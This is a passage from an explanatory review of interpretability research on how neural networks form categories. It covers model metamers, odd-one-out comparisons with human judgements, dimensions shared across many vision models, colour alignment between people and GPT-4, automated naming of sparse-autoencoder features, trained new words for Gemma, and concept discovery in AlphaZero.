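Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck on real activations, because the five-step encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error on both networks but the least agreement. They add that the dictionaries may be too small. The activations also may not fit the theory. The artificial data came from a sparse dictionary with exactly 40 active directions per example, and no one has shown that Pythia's or DINOv2's activations have this structure.

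## Comparing networks with one another and with people

A category found in one network may be an accident of that network's starting weights or of the method used to find it. If many independently trained networks group the same inputs together, an accident in one network is a less likely explanation. Comparing the networks with people then shows which of the recurring categories people also use.

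Agreement between networks can still be misleading, because a method that always makes the same mistake, as sparse autoencoders do with absorption, will make it in every network. Networks may also agree because they learned from the same photographs. And a category that only one network has can still be very important to that network's computation.

### Inputs that a network cannot tell apart

Most computer screens show yellow by mixing red and green light. Most people can't tell the mixture from pure yellow light because both affect the eye in the same way. Vision scientists call stimuli metamers if they differ physically but produce the same response at some stage of a sensory system.

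Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They ran a photograph through a network and recorded the network's activation at one stage. They then ran an image of random noise through the same network and calculated how to change each pixel slightly to bring the image's activation closer to the photograph's. They made those changes, kept the network's weights fixed, and repeated the process until the two activations nearly matched.

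Suppose an image has three pixels, and a layer adds the first two and copies the third. The photograph (3, 1, 2) then has the activation (4, 2). Starting from the noise image (1, 2, 0), the search reduces the squared distance to (4, 2) by moving each pixel a quarter of the way along its gradient:

| Step | Image | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| start | (1, 2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 1 | (1.5, 2.5, 1) | (4, 1) |
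| 2 | (1.5, 2.5, 1.5) | (4, 1.5) |
| end | (1.5, 2.5, 2) | (4, 2) |

The final image differs from the photograph, but both produce the same activation in the layer, because the activation doesn't depend on how brightness is divided between the first two pixels. Later layers receive only this activation, so they can't recover the difference. The group of inputs that produce the same activation can therefore grow from one stage to the next, but it can't shrink.

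All the images with the activation (4, 2) form a network category in a strict sense. Finding its members requires no labels or preset number of clusters. Multiplying one of the layer's numbers by 20, which changed the clusters of the four animals, would not change which images are exact metamers. In practice, metamers match only approximately, so Feather and colleagues accepted one only if its activation was far closer to the original's than the activations of random pairs of training examples were to each other, and if the network classified the metamer and the original alike.

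### Who can recognise a metamer

Feather and colleagues tested five standard object-recognition networks, then five more trained on larger datasets. People sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. People's accuracy on metamers fell with each successive network stage and was near chance at the latest stages, although the networks recognised those metamers as well as the original photographs. Many late-stage metamers look like noise, and people's answers to them showed no reliable pattern. The researchers found the same pattern of results with two speech networks, where listeners had to pick the word they heard from 793 options.

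The researchers asked people to recognise the metamers rather than to say whether they looked identical to the originals. People can notice many differences that are irrelevant to naming an object, so requiring the metamers to look identical would fail networks unfairly. But passing the recognition test proves little, since a network that just copied its input would pass it perfectly.

Several changes to the networks affected how well people did:

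| Change | Effect on people's recognition |
|---|---|
| Training without labels | Better at some middle stages, still near chance at the last |
| Training on pictures with altered textures | None |
| Adversarial training | Clear improvement |
| Training with random changes to the images | Much less benefit than adversarial training |
| Smoothing signals before each step that shrinks them | Large improvement at middle stages, little at the last |

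In adversarial training, a program looks for tiny changes to each picture that make the network answer wrongly, and the network learns to answer correctly anyway. This makes the network more robust, but robustness doesn't seem to explain why its metamers are recognisable. Across a large set of adversarially trained networks, robustness and metamer recognisability had no significant correlation (0.31). No change to the networks made late-stage metamers as recognisable as natural images or sounds.

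Feather and colleagues also gave each network's metamers to the other networks. Metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50 were generally unrecognisable to both the other networks and people, while those from adversarially trained networks were easier to recognise. Across 219 stages of vision networks, people and other networks largely recognised metamers from the same stages. The researchers conclude that each network ignores some differences that people and other networks do not, and that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities.

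*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation. Its method adjusts one image to match several networks, switching between them every few steps. Late-layer metamers for single networks were again unrecognisable, but those for groups of networks could look natural. In the three-pixel example, suppose a second network copies the first pixel and adds the other two, so that the photograph's activation is (3, 3). Each network has infinitely many metamers, but only the photograph matches both.

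The search method also affects the result. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to find images that a network treats alike. For late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far better than they recognised metamers, even though the images were further from the original photographs. A network's category may therefore contain many recognisable images that a search starting from noise rarely reaches. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not sample a network's metamers evenly.

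People might have peculiarities too, which would make the networks less unusual than they seem. Nobody can make metamers for a person in the same way, because the method requires access to every internal response. *MAME* describes a search that uses people's perceptual feedback instead. Feather and colleagues doubt that such peculiarities are unavoidable, because changes to training and design reduced them in networks.

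Metamers are also unusual inputs. A network that treats a patch of noise as a dog has probably never classified such noise before, much as the network in the weekday experiment had never processed an activation halfway between Wednesday and Thursday. The metamer experiment shows how far a category extends beyond ordinary pictures, but researchers need a different method to find out how a network groups ordinary pictures.

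### The same odd-one-out task for people and networks

In an odd-one-out task, a participant sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least. The Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way* gives the example of a guitar, an elephant and a chair. The third picture supplies a context, so people can judge similarity without being told which property to consider.

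Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used the odd-one-out task to compare people with VGG-16, an image classifier. They used 4.7 million existing human choices about pictures of 1,854 objects, and simulated 20 million choices for the network using 24,102 photographs of the same objects. For each set of three photographs, they computed the dot product of the second-to-last layer's activations for every pair. The odd one out was the photograph not in the pair with the highest dot product.

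The same algorithm then looked for dimensions that would explain each set of choices. It gives every object a list of numbers, y, none of them negative. The probability of pairing objects i and j when the third is k is

p = exp(yᵢ·yⱼ) / [exp(yᵢ·yⱼ) + exp(yᵢ·yₖ) + exp(yⱼ·yₖ)]

Suppose there are two dimensions, "wooden" and "animal", with the guitar at (2, 0), the chair at (1.5, 0) and the elephant at (0, 2). The dot product of the guitar and chair is 3, and the dot products of the other two pairs are 0. The exponentials are 20.1, 1 and 1, so the probability that the elephant is the odd one out is 20.1/22.1, or 0.91.

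The algorithm starts with 150 random dimensions, adjusts them to predict the choices, pushes most of the objects' values on them towards zero and drops dimensions that matter for few objects. Researchers don't specify the dimensions' names or how many should remain. Mahner and colleagues ran the algorithm from 32 random starts and kept the most reproducible result. This left 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16. The 70 dimensions captured 84% of the variance in the network's similarities.

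Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, then looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension. They judged whether it was semantic (such as food or technology), visual (such as round or green), mixed or unclear. Most human dimensions were semantic and only a few were mixed. VGG-16 had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions. The raters called a similar share unclear for people (five of 68, or 7.35%) and for VGG-16 (six of 70, or 8.57%).

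In a preprint of their study, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) report that dimensions the raters could not interpret accounted for 8.02% of the variance in VGG-16's dimensions and 3.83% in people's. These dimensions may be categories that have no human name, or they may be artefacts of the factorisation. Four other networks showed the same visual bias as VGG-16. The bias was smaller in CLIP, which learned to match images with text.

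### Matches that failed on inspection

At first, the dimensions of VGG-16 seemed similar to human ones. The researchers matched each human dimension with the most similar network dimension, and the best pairs had a correlation of 0.80. Three standard checks also supported the names people had given the network's dimensions. Heat maps showed that the expected parts of a picture drove each dimension. Pictures generated to maximise a dimension mostly fitted its name, and editing a picture's colour, shape or background generally changed the expected dimensions.

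Mahner and colleagues found the differences by looking for pictures that scored high on a human dimension and low on the matching network dimension, or the reverse. The human "animal" dimension was consistently high for animals. The matching dimension in VGG-16 was very low for some animals and high for cages, mesh and natural objects. The network dimension that matched the human one for string-like things also included other objects, possibly because they were thin and curved.

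A labelled probe for "animal" might have scored well on VGG-16 without revealing the cages. Someone looking only at the highest-scoring pictures would have missed them too, since a name can fit those pictures but not the lower-scoring ones. The dimension may be a network category that "animal" describes only roughly, perhaps one based on textures or on the places where photographers find animals. It may also be a mixture of several categories, like the molecules in Peng and colleagues' theory.

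The same choice can also come from different dimensions. In the invented example, people might pair the guitar and chair because both are wooden, and a network might do so because both are brown. With suitable numbers, their choices would be identical. Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time, recalculated the choices, and found that people and VGG-16 often made the same choice based on different dimensions.

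However, only people performed the task. Mahner and colleagues calculated the network's choices from its activations, using a rule they had selected. As with clustering, a different measure of similarity could give different choices. They also removed dimensions only from their description of VGG-16, leaving the network itself unchanged. So the study compares how people and a network arrange objects, but it doesn't show that the network uses the "animal" dimension when it classifies a photograph.

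### Dimensions that recur in many networks

A year later, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, extended the approach to 162 vision networks. For each network, they made a table, S, of the similarities between 22,248 photographs. They then looked for a table W, without negative numbers, that minimised

½‖S - WWᵀ‖²

Each of W's 50 columns gives the strength of one dimension on every photograph. Because all the networks processed the same photographs, the researchers could compare dimensions directly between networks, even though the networks' activations had different lengths and no common axes.

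The researchers scored the match between two dimensions by the square of their cosine similarity. For example, if a dimension in one network has strengths of (3, 3, 0, 0) for dolphin, shark, cow and lizard, and one in another network has (4, 3, 1, 0), the score is 0.94. Shuffling the animals in the second list still gives 0.37 on average, because lists without negative numbers tend to overlap. The researchers therefore corrected their scores for the overlap expected by chance. They paired the dimensions of every two networks one to one, and defined the universality of a dimension as its average score across the other 161 networks.

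Universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. A score of 1 was unattainable because repeated analyses of the same network typically agreed only up to 0.84. Untrained networks scored near zero, so the method doesn't produce universal dimensions by itself. The networks ranked in largely the same order on a different collection of photographs that had cluttered scenes and odd viewpoints.

Online participants labelled 1,059 of the 8,100 dimensions after seeing the 64 photographs on which each dimension was strongest. They found no common object, concept or appearance in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. They labelled 80% of the most universal dimensions as semantic or a mixture of semantic and visual. The most universal dimensions also tended to separate kinds of object, such as dogs from chairs, while the least universal varied mostly among photographs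 of the same kind of object.

These results are compatible with the visual bias found in the 2025 study, because a network can have mostly visual dimensions and still share mainly its semantic ones with other networks. Part of the difference between the two studies comes from how they counted mixed dimensions. The 2025 study grouped them with the visual dimensions to show how networks differ from people, and the 2026 study grouped them with the semantic dimensions to show what networks share.

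Networks with more universal dimensions were better at predicting human odd-one-out choices (a correlation of 0.76) and activity in an area of the macaque brain that responds to objects (0.74). Within each network, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of the human choices and the other half predicted 37%, a small but reliable difference. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, also found dimensions at every depth that recur across networks with different designs and tasks. Some represent simple image statistics and others represent meaning.

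Mahner, Lam and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the network's similarity table. The loss had almost no correlation (0.01 overall) with the dimension's universality, or how consistently it recurred across networks. This is the most important result for finding unfamiliar categories, because a search that kept only shared dimensions would discard much of each network's structure. Some of the discarded dimensions might be noise, but others could be categories that people don't have.

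### Matching items by their distances alone

All these comparisons rely on knowing which item in one set corresponds to which in the other. When researchers correlate two dissimilarity matrices, they line up "red" in one with "red" in the other. A high correlation may reflect broad agreement, such as reds being far from blues, and hide disagreement about individual shades.

Gromov-Wasserstein alignment removes the names and tries to recover them from the distances. It looks for a table Γ that minimises

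Σ (Dᵢⱼ - D'ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where D and D' hold the distances in the two systems, and Γᵢₖ is the weight for matching item i in one with item k in the other. The sum covers every combination of i, j, k and l. A matching is good if items that are close together in one system have partners that are close together in the other.

Suppose that in one system red and orange are 0.2 apart, orange and blue 0.7, and red and blue 0.8. The other system has three unnamed items, with x and z 0.3 apart, x and y 0.7, and y and z 0.9. There are six ways to pair them. The last column adds up the squared differences between corresponding distances:

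| Red | Orange | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | z | 0.54 |
| x | z | y | 0.06 |
| y | x | z | 0.42 |
| y | z | x | 0.66 |
| z | x | y | 0.02 |
| z | y | x | 0.74 |

The best match pairs z with red, x with orange and y with blue. If all three distances were equal, every pairing would tie. The four animals also produce ties because they form a rectangle. Matching their distance table with itself gives four perfect solutions, including one that swaps dolphin with lizard and shark with cow. The method can identify only items whose pattern of distances is distinctive.

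Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used this method to compare how people and language models judge the similarity of 93 colours. They averaged dissimilarity ratings of colour pairs from 426 people with typical colour vision and, separately, from 257 people with red-green colour blindness. They also asked OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs, giving each colour as a six-character code. For comparison, they calculated distances between the colours in RGB, which describes mixtures of light on a screen, and LAB, a colour space designed to reflect human perception.

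With 93 items, nobody can try every pairing, and a search can get stuck on a poor one. The researchers ran it 500 times and kept the solution with the lowest total, using the names only afterwards to check it. The table compares each set of distances with those of people who have typical colour vision:

| Compared with | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
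| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

LAB and GPT-4 have similar correlations with human judgements, but GPT-4 matched 85 colours correctly and LAB only four. Guessing would match about 1% of colours correctly. The matching rate may exaggerate the gap, because a colour matched with its nearest neighbour counts as a failure, just like one matched with its opposite. GPT-3.5, for example, scored low even though it often paired colours with similar ones.

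The 91.4% matching rate is limited evidence about GPT-4's own categories, because Kawakita and colleagues compared the model's answers, not its activations. They note that its internal representation of colour could still differ from ours. The researchers began the prompt by telling the model that people had described the colours, which may have led it to predict human ratings. GPT-4 was also trained on human text, probably mostly in English, and the participants came from an English-speaking region. When the researchers showed colour patches to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, the matching rate was slightly lower.

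### Do networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are approaching a shared representation. In Mahner, Lam and colleagues' summary, networks become more alike as they grow, even if they differ in design, training goal and data, or if one processes images and another text. If this is right, we could learn much about the categories of other large networks by studying one, and peculiar categories would become rarer.

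Networks may converge because they all learn about the same world. If dogs and chairs differ in many ways, any network that learns enough from pictures should separate them, whatever its design. Mahner, Lam and colleagues suggest this as a plausible explanation for their universal dimensions, and the match with human choices and macaque brain activity is consistent with it. Other researchers had further trained nine networks to match human similarity judgements, and universality rose in eight of them.

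Their data give less support for the role of size. Universality had almost no correlation with a network's number of parameters (0.08) or its accuracy on ImageNet (-0.04). An earlier study, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), found that size and design had essentially no effect on how well networks matched human judgements, while training data and training goal mattered much more. Neither finding refutes the hypothesis. Universality is an average over 162 networks of all sizes, so the largest could be growing more similar to one another but not to the rest.

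Some of the apparent convergence may come from how similarity is measured. According to the same summary by Mahner, Lam and colleagues, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that greater width and depth can inflate similarity scores. Width can do this because random activations made up of very many numbers are all about equally far apart, so two unrelated networks can have similar distance tables. They argue that the similarity left after correction is mainly in which inputs are close neighbours.

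Local agreement between networks would support narrow categories more than broad ones. Two networks could both place photographs of dolphins next to photographs of sharks, while one places sea animals as a whole nearer to land animals and the other places them nearer to boats. Researchers would then find the same small clusters in both networks but different large ones.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) raises another objection, that networks can behave similarly with very different representations. The odd-one-out study found the same when it compared a network with people. So if a large network gives the answers we expect, that is weak evidence that it has our categories.

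*Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues, 2025) finds that image and text networks seem to align only when their data share enough information. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" may lead both networks to similar categories for dogs and beaches, but it does not help the text network learn a category for the texture of wet sand.

### Agreement from shared training data

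Networks may develop similar categories because they learn about the same world or because they train on the same kind of data, and these explanations are hard to separate. People took the photographs in the usual training collections, mostly of things they have names for, and often chose which ones to keep. Networks that learn from such collections may share human categories because those categories shaped the data. Training without labels doesn't remove this influence, because the photographs still center on things people wanted to photograph, such as dogs.

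Mahner, Lam and colleagues tried to separate the effects of design, training goal and data by comparing networks that differed mainly in one respect. Universality was similar in six networks trained on ImageNet and six trained on a much larger version of it. It also varied little among seven versions of CLIP trained on different collections of captioned web images. The researchers conclude that no single choice accounts for universality.

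Those collections all contain a broad range of pictures from the same kinds of sources. In a separate group of four networks that differed only in their training data, the one trained only on faces had a universality of 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for those trained on varied objects. A network may therefore need training on a wide range of objects to develop the shared dimensions, but it doesn't seem to need any particular collection.

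Some of the comparisons were also too small to rule out an effect. Nine networks trained on the same images with three different goals did not differ significantly in universality, even though the estimated effect of the goal was large. The task had a clear effect among 23 networks that shared a design and training images. Those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and the network trained to remove noise from images had the least universal ones.

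People chose the test photographs, just as they chose the training pictures. Mahner, Lam and colleagues took the photographs from 1,854 object categories, all with ordinary names, and acknowledge that both the photographs and the networks are biased towards things people find useful. A network category for something outside that selection, such as a type of shadow or an image compression fault, would be unlikely to appear in any of the 162 networks' dimensions, no matter how many of the networks had it.

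## Naming network categories and teaching them to people

For each category it finds, a search without labels produces a list of inputs and a cluster or direction in activation space. Somebody then has to work out what the inputs have in common. Annotators sometimes give up, as they did with 36 of the BERT clusters. More often they find a name and then need a way to check whether it is right.

Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, point out that when a network learns its own concepts, users have to interpret them. They consider such networks less trustworthy than networks trained on labelled concepts. But training with labels doesn't guarantee correct names either. Sinha and Zhang describe an experiment in which Raman and co-workers covered the part of each picture that contained a labelled concept and found that the networks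 still produced values for it. If a unit trained with the label "beak" stays active when the beak is covered, it must be responding to something else in the picture, so "beak" is at best part of the right name.

### Airplanes and shiny tubes

Network dissection is a method for naming single neurons in image networks. It compares the region of each picture where a neuron is most active with regions that a segmentation program has outlined and labelled. Bau and colleagues applied it to a network trained to recognise scenes. They concluded that the network had learned the category "airplane" while learning to classify airfields and hangars, although nobody had given it that label.

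Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that this conclusion depends on human interpretation. He is willing to credit networks with concepts, which he thinks require certain abilities but not consciousness. He distinguishes a concept's extension, the set of things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes relations such as "a cat is an animal and usually has fur". If one neuron helps to recognise several kinds of scene, the network has probably learned a relation between concepts as well as a list of pictures, but it is doubtful whether that neuron should be called "airplane".

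The segmentation program has a fixed list of labels, so it reports the best match on the list even if the right description isn't there. Räz compares this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, that the best of a limited set of explanations may still be false. Ramaswamy and colleagues found an example in which the same neuron was labeled "pool table" with one photograph collection and "horse" with another.

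People could instead look at the regions themselves and name them freely, but one region fits many descriptions. Räz suggests that where we see an airplane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. He connects this with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's indeterminacy of reference, the problem that examples alone don't settle what a word refers to.

New examples can rule out some of the possible names for a neuron's category. If every shiny tube in a photograph collection is an airplane, "airplane" and "shiny tube" fit equally well. A picture of a polished milk tanker or a matt black airplane would separate them. If the neuron responds to the tanker and not the black airplane, "airplane" is wrong, but "shiny tube", "shiny vehicle" and "curved metal reflecting the sky" all remain possible. More pictures can rule out more names, but people only test for the differences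 they think of.

Räz finds the same weakness in other methods. Researchers can generate an artificial image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible, but someone still has to say what the image shows. Concept activation vectors let users define a concept with as many examples as they want, which narrows the range of possible meanings without reducing it to one. He recommends combining methods that are likely to make different mistakes, because agreement between them is more convincing when their mistakes differ. He also suggests testing the methods on artificial data with labels for the parts of each object as well as the whole object.

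These remedies help to check a proposed name, but they are less help with a category that nobody has a name for. Räz limits his discussion to concepts that people can grasp.

Naming categories one at a time may also be a mistake, because what a category covers can depend on the other categories in the same system. Räz illustrates this with research by Zaslavsky and colleagues on colour terms. Languages with different numbers of colour terms draw the borders between colours in different places throughout the palette. If a network had one category for everything we call green or blue, the name "green" would fit many of its members but wrongly suggest that the category excludes blue. Räz cautions that colours are unusual, because they exclude one another and don't form a hierarchy.

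### Names written by a language model

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to name by hand. Researchers therefore give a language model the inputs on which a feature is most active and ask it for a description. To score the description, they ask a language model to use it to predict where the feature will be active on new inputs. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score as

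score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

where yₘ is 1 if the feature is active on text m and 0 if it isn't, ŷₘ is the model's prediction, and the bracket counts 1 for each correct prediction. The score is therefore the share of the M texts that the model gets right.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests descriptions of neurons in a language model designed to keep most of its neurons inactive at any time. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 randomly chosen neurons from its strongest examples. Using only the description, it classified 20 new examples, ten with the neuron active and ten with it inactive. Guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model's neurons averaged 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width.

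A name can score highly even if it is much too broad. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000, and its name fits those tokens and nine times as many others. The name fits all ten active examples. If the researchers pick the silent examples at random, fewer than one in 100 will fit it, so the expected score is above 0.99. A name can also score highly while missing exceptions. For the Gemma feature that responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", the name "starts with S" would score almost perfectly, because ten random silent examples would hardly ever include "short".

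A name can also be too narrow. For example, a feature might have strength 9 on half of its inputs and strength 1 on the other half, while its description fits only the strong half. *Sparse Transformer* chooses active examples in proportion to their strength, so on average nine of the ten active examples would come from the strong half. The expected score is (9 + 10)/20, or 0.95. Choosing active examples evenly would reduce it to (5 + 10)/20, or 0.75.

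*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported such a drop. Scores were significantly lower on randomly selected text than on a mixture that included the strongest examples, though the learned features still scored higher than the baselines. The name "animal" had the same fault for the VGG-16 dimension that also responded to cages.

A more basic limit is that the describing model learned its vocabulary from human text. It has far more names to choose from than a segmentation program, but a category that takes a page to explain would probably score badly, as would a meaningless feature. Researchers who use the score to choose between dictionaries will therefore tend to favour features that are easy to put into words.

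### Good scores for an untrained network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked what the scores would be if a network had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each model's activations and on those of several altered versions:

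- the same model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same model with random weights everywhere except in the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with a new random vector in place of each token, every time the token appeared

They expected names to fail on the last version, the control. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, described 100 features from each SAE. The researchers then marked words in new texts and asked the model which marks fitted the description. They scored how well its answers separated correct marks from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

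For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained network and the randomised ones overlapped, while the control scored near chance. On several standard measures, the SAEs also reconstructed the randomised networks' activations about as well as the trained network's.

The names may still have been correct. In a randomised network, each token still has its own vector, which is the same every time the token appears. Random weights scramble these vectors but don't necessarily make them alike. A feature that is active whenever the input is "cheese" is correctly named "cheese", even if the network has learned nothing about cheese. When the control gave each token a different vector at every occurrence, the names no longer matched when the features were active.

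Heap and colleagues give a simple argument for why the structure can survive. Suppose an input x is a combination of a few directions, x = Dz, where D holds the directions and z their strengths. Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the strengths stay the same, so the same few items are active on each input. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In experiments with small artificial networks, the researchers found signs that random networks may make their inputs sparser. They leave open whether the language-model results arise because random networks preserve existing sparsity or because they add to it.

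They did find a measure that separated trained networks from randomised ones, the entropy of each feature's activity over different tokens. This entropy is higher the more widely the activity spreads. In trained networks it rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract properties. In randomised networks it was generally lower and did not rise this way, so their features mostly stood for one token or a few.

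Naming scores for trained and randomised networks don't always overlap. Randomised versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively poorly, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which naming scores separated a trained one-layer network from a random one. They tested only the Pythia family. They also don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in a trained network, since an average over 100 features could hide some complex ones.

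A description that predicts a feature's activity on new text doesn't show that the network learned the feature in training. Stability seems a better guide, because Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable features in a random GPT-2 than in the trained one.

### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for inventing new names for a network's categories instead of looking for the best existing ones. They assume that people and machines divide the world differently, so each has concepts the other lacks. Even where the concepts seem to match, they expect careful inspection to reveal differences.

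Using an existing word for a network's category can hide how it differs from the human one. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single activation that correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would prefer to call its category "sentiment-M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has described.

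They consider the objection that existing words are enough, because any concept can be described at sufficient length. They accept that this may be possible but argue that such a description would be too cumbersome to use. People can combine "house" with other words to make "houseboat" or "courthouse", but they could hardly do that with a paragraph defining a house. A useful new word also has to be general enough to apply often and specific enough to be informative.

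Another objection is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues reply that people can't understand why a meaningless change to a prompt sometimes changes a model's answer completely, and that machines that surpass people will have more concepts that people lack. The comparisons of vision networks, which found both shared and unshared dimensions, don't settle this argument about the future.

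To show how a new word might work, Hewitt and colleagues trained one for Gemma, a language model. A language model represents each token in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding. They added a token w with a new embedding E_w and put it into ordinary instructions. Each instruction x came with a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r. Training then solved

min over E_w of the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

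where the loss L encourages the model to favour the preferred response over the rejected one. The procedure adjusts only the numbers in E_w. All the model's other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

The first new word replaced "ensure" in instructions such as "ensure that the response is between 400-600 words". The preferred responses had the requested length, unlike the rejected ones. On instructions held back from training, Gemma never met the length requirement with "ensure", but did so much more often with the new word.

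A second word stood for diversity. The researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, write several different responses to each instruction, then trained the new word so that Gemma would prefer a later response to the one before it. To test the word, they asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds a given number within ten attempts 69% of the time, since 1 - (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69. Without the word, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 attempts found the number only about 20% of the time, close to the 2/9 expected if it gave only those two answers. With the word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more.

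Both words help people control a model, but people chose the concepts and already had names for them. Hewitt and colleagues describe the experiments as teaching human concepts to a machine.

Their third word was instead meant to stand for Gemma's own idea of a good response. They sampled several responses to each instruction from Gemma, had Gemma score them, and used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. They trained the new word in the sentence "Give me a response you think is ___". When they later asked for a response that was "extremely ___", Gemma gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 over 50 samples, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not ___".

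Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when the request used the new word, and refused when the word was negated. The responses Gemma scored lowest were often refusals. The researchers had not built this pattern into the word, so the finding, though small, suggests that people can learn something about a model from a trained word.

It is weaker evidence for a machine concept, though. People chose response quality as the subject and asked Gemma for the scores. The test compares the new word with its negation rather than with the ordinary word "good", so some of the 0.6 gap may come from "not". Training can also place E_w anywhere in the embedding space, including places no ordinary word occupies, so an embedding that produces a certain behaviour needn't match a category the model uses when it reads ordinary text.

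Researchers could apply the method to a category found without labels. For instance, they could prefer responses that activate an unexplained SAE feature and reject those that don't. This would give them a word that makes Gemma produce examples of the category. But people would have to study the examples to learn what the word means, and they would face Räz's problem again, because "effusive", "long" and "enthusiastic about food" might all fit the same recipe.

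### Finding chess concepts in AlphaZero

It may be possible to teach people a category without naming it. Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person and learned by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* still found many human chess concepts in the trained network by using probes. Other probes could also read many such concepts from the early layers of the 270-million-parameter chess network.

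In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. These positions were likely to involve something the program learned late in training.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations and estimating how good each one is. For every position, the researchers took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and some that it judged to be worse. They ignored pairs with similar ratings, since the choice between those could be arbitrary. They then looked for a vector v that solves

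minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the preferred continuation, z⁻ₜ is the activation after t moves of a worse one, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong throughout the preferred continuation as in the worse one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the formula as written, so a working version has to require a gap between the two sides.

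Take a gap of 1 and activations with only two numbers:

| Step | Preferred continuation | Worse continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

At step 1 the activations differ by (2, 0), so 2v₁ must be at least 1. At step 2 they differ by (2, -1), so 2v₁ - v₂ must be at least 1. The smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0), which gives the second number zero weight. The labels come from AlphaZero's own preferences between continuations, not from a person labelling the positions with a concept.

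The method still contains human assumptions. It treats a concept as a direction and prefers vectors with few nonzero entries, although many other vectors would satisfy the same inequalities. A vector found from one position may also describe only that position, so Schut and colleagues needed a way to select the useful vectors.

### Testing whether a concept is teachable and new

Schut and colleagues count something as a concept only if one player can teach it to another. They first tested this on a student network. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are other chess positions where the same inequalities hold. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's best move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to copy the final version's move preferences on some prototypes and tested it on the rest.

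Any lesson from a stronger player might help, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those students improved less. In the examples they present, 50 rounds of training on prototypes brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. The selection removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

Students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than students taught with random positions did. So the prototypes may be better teaching material in general, which may partly explain students' progress on a concept's own puzzles.

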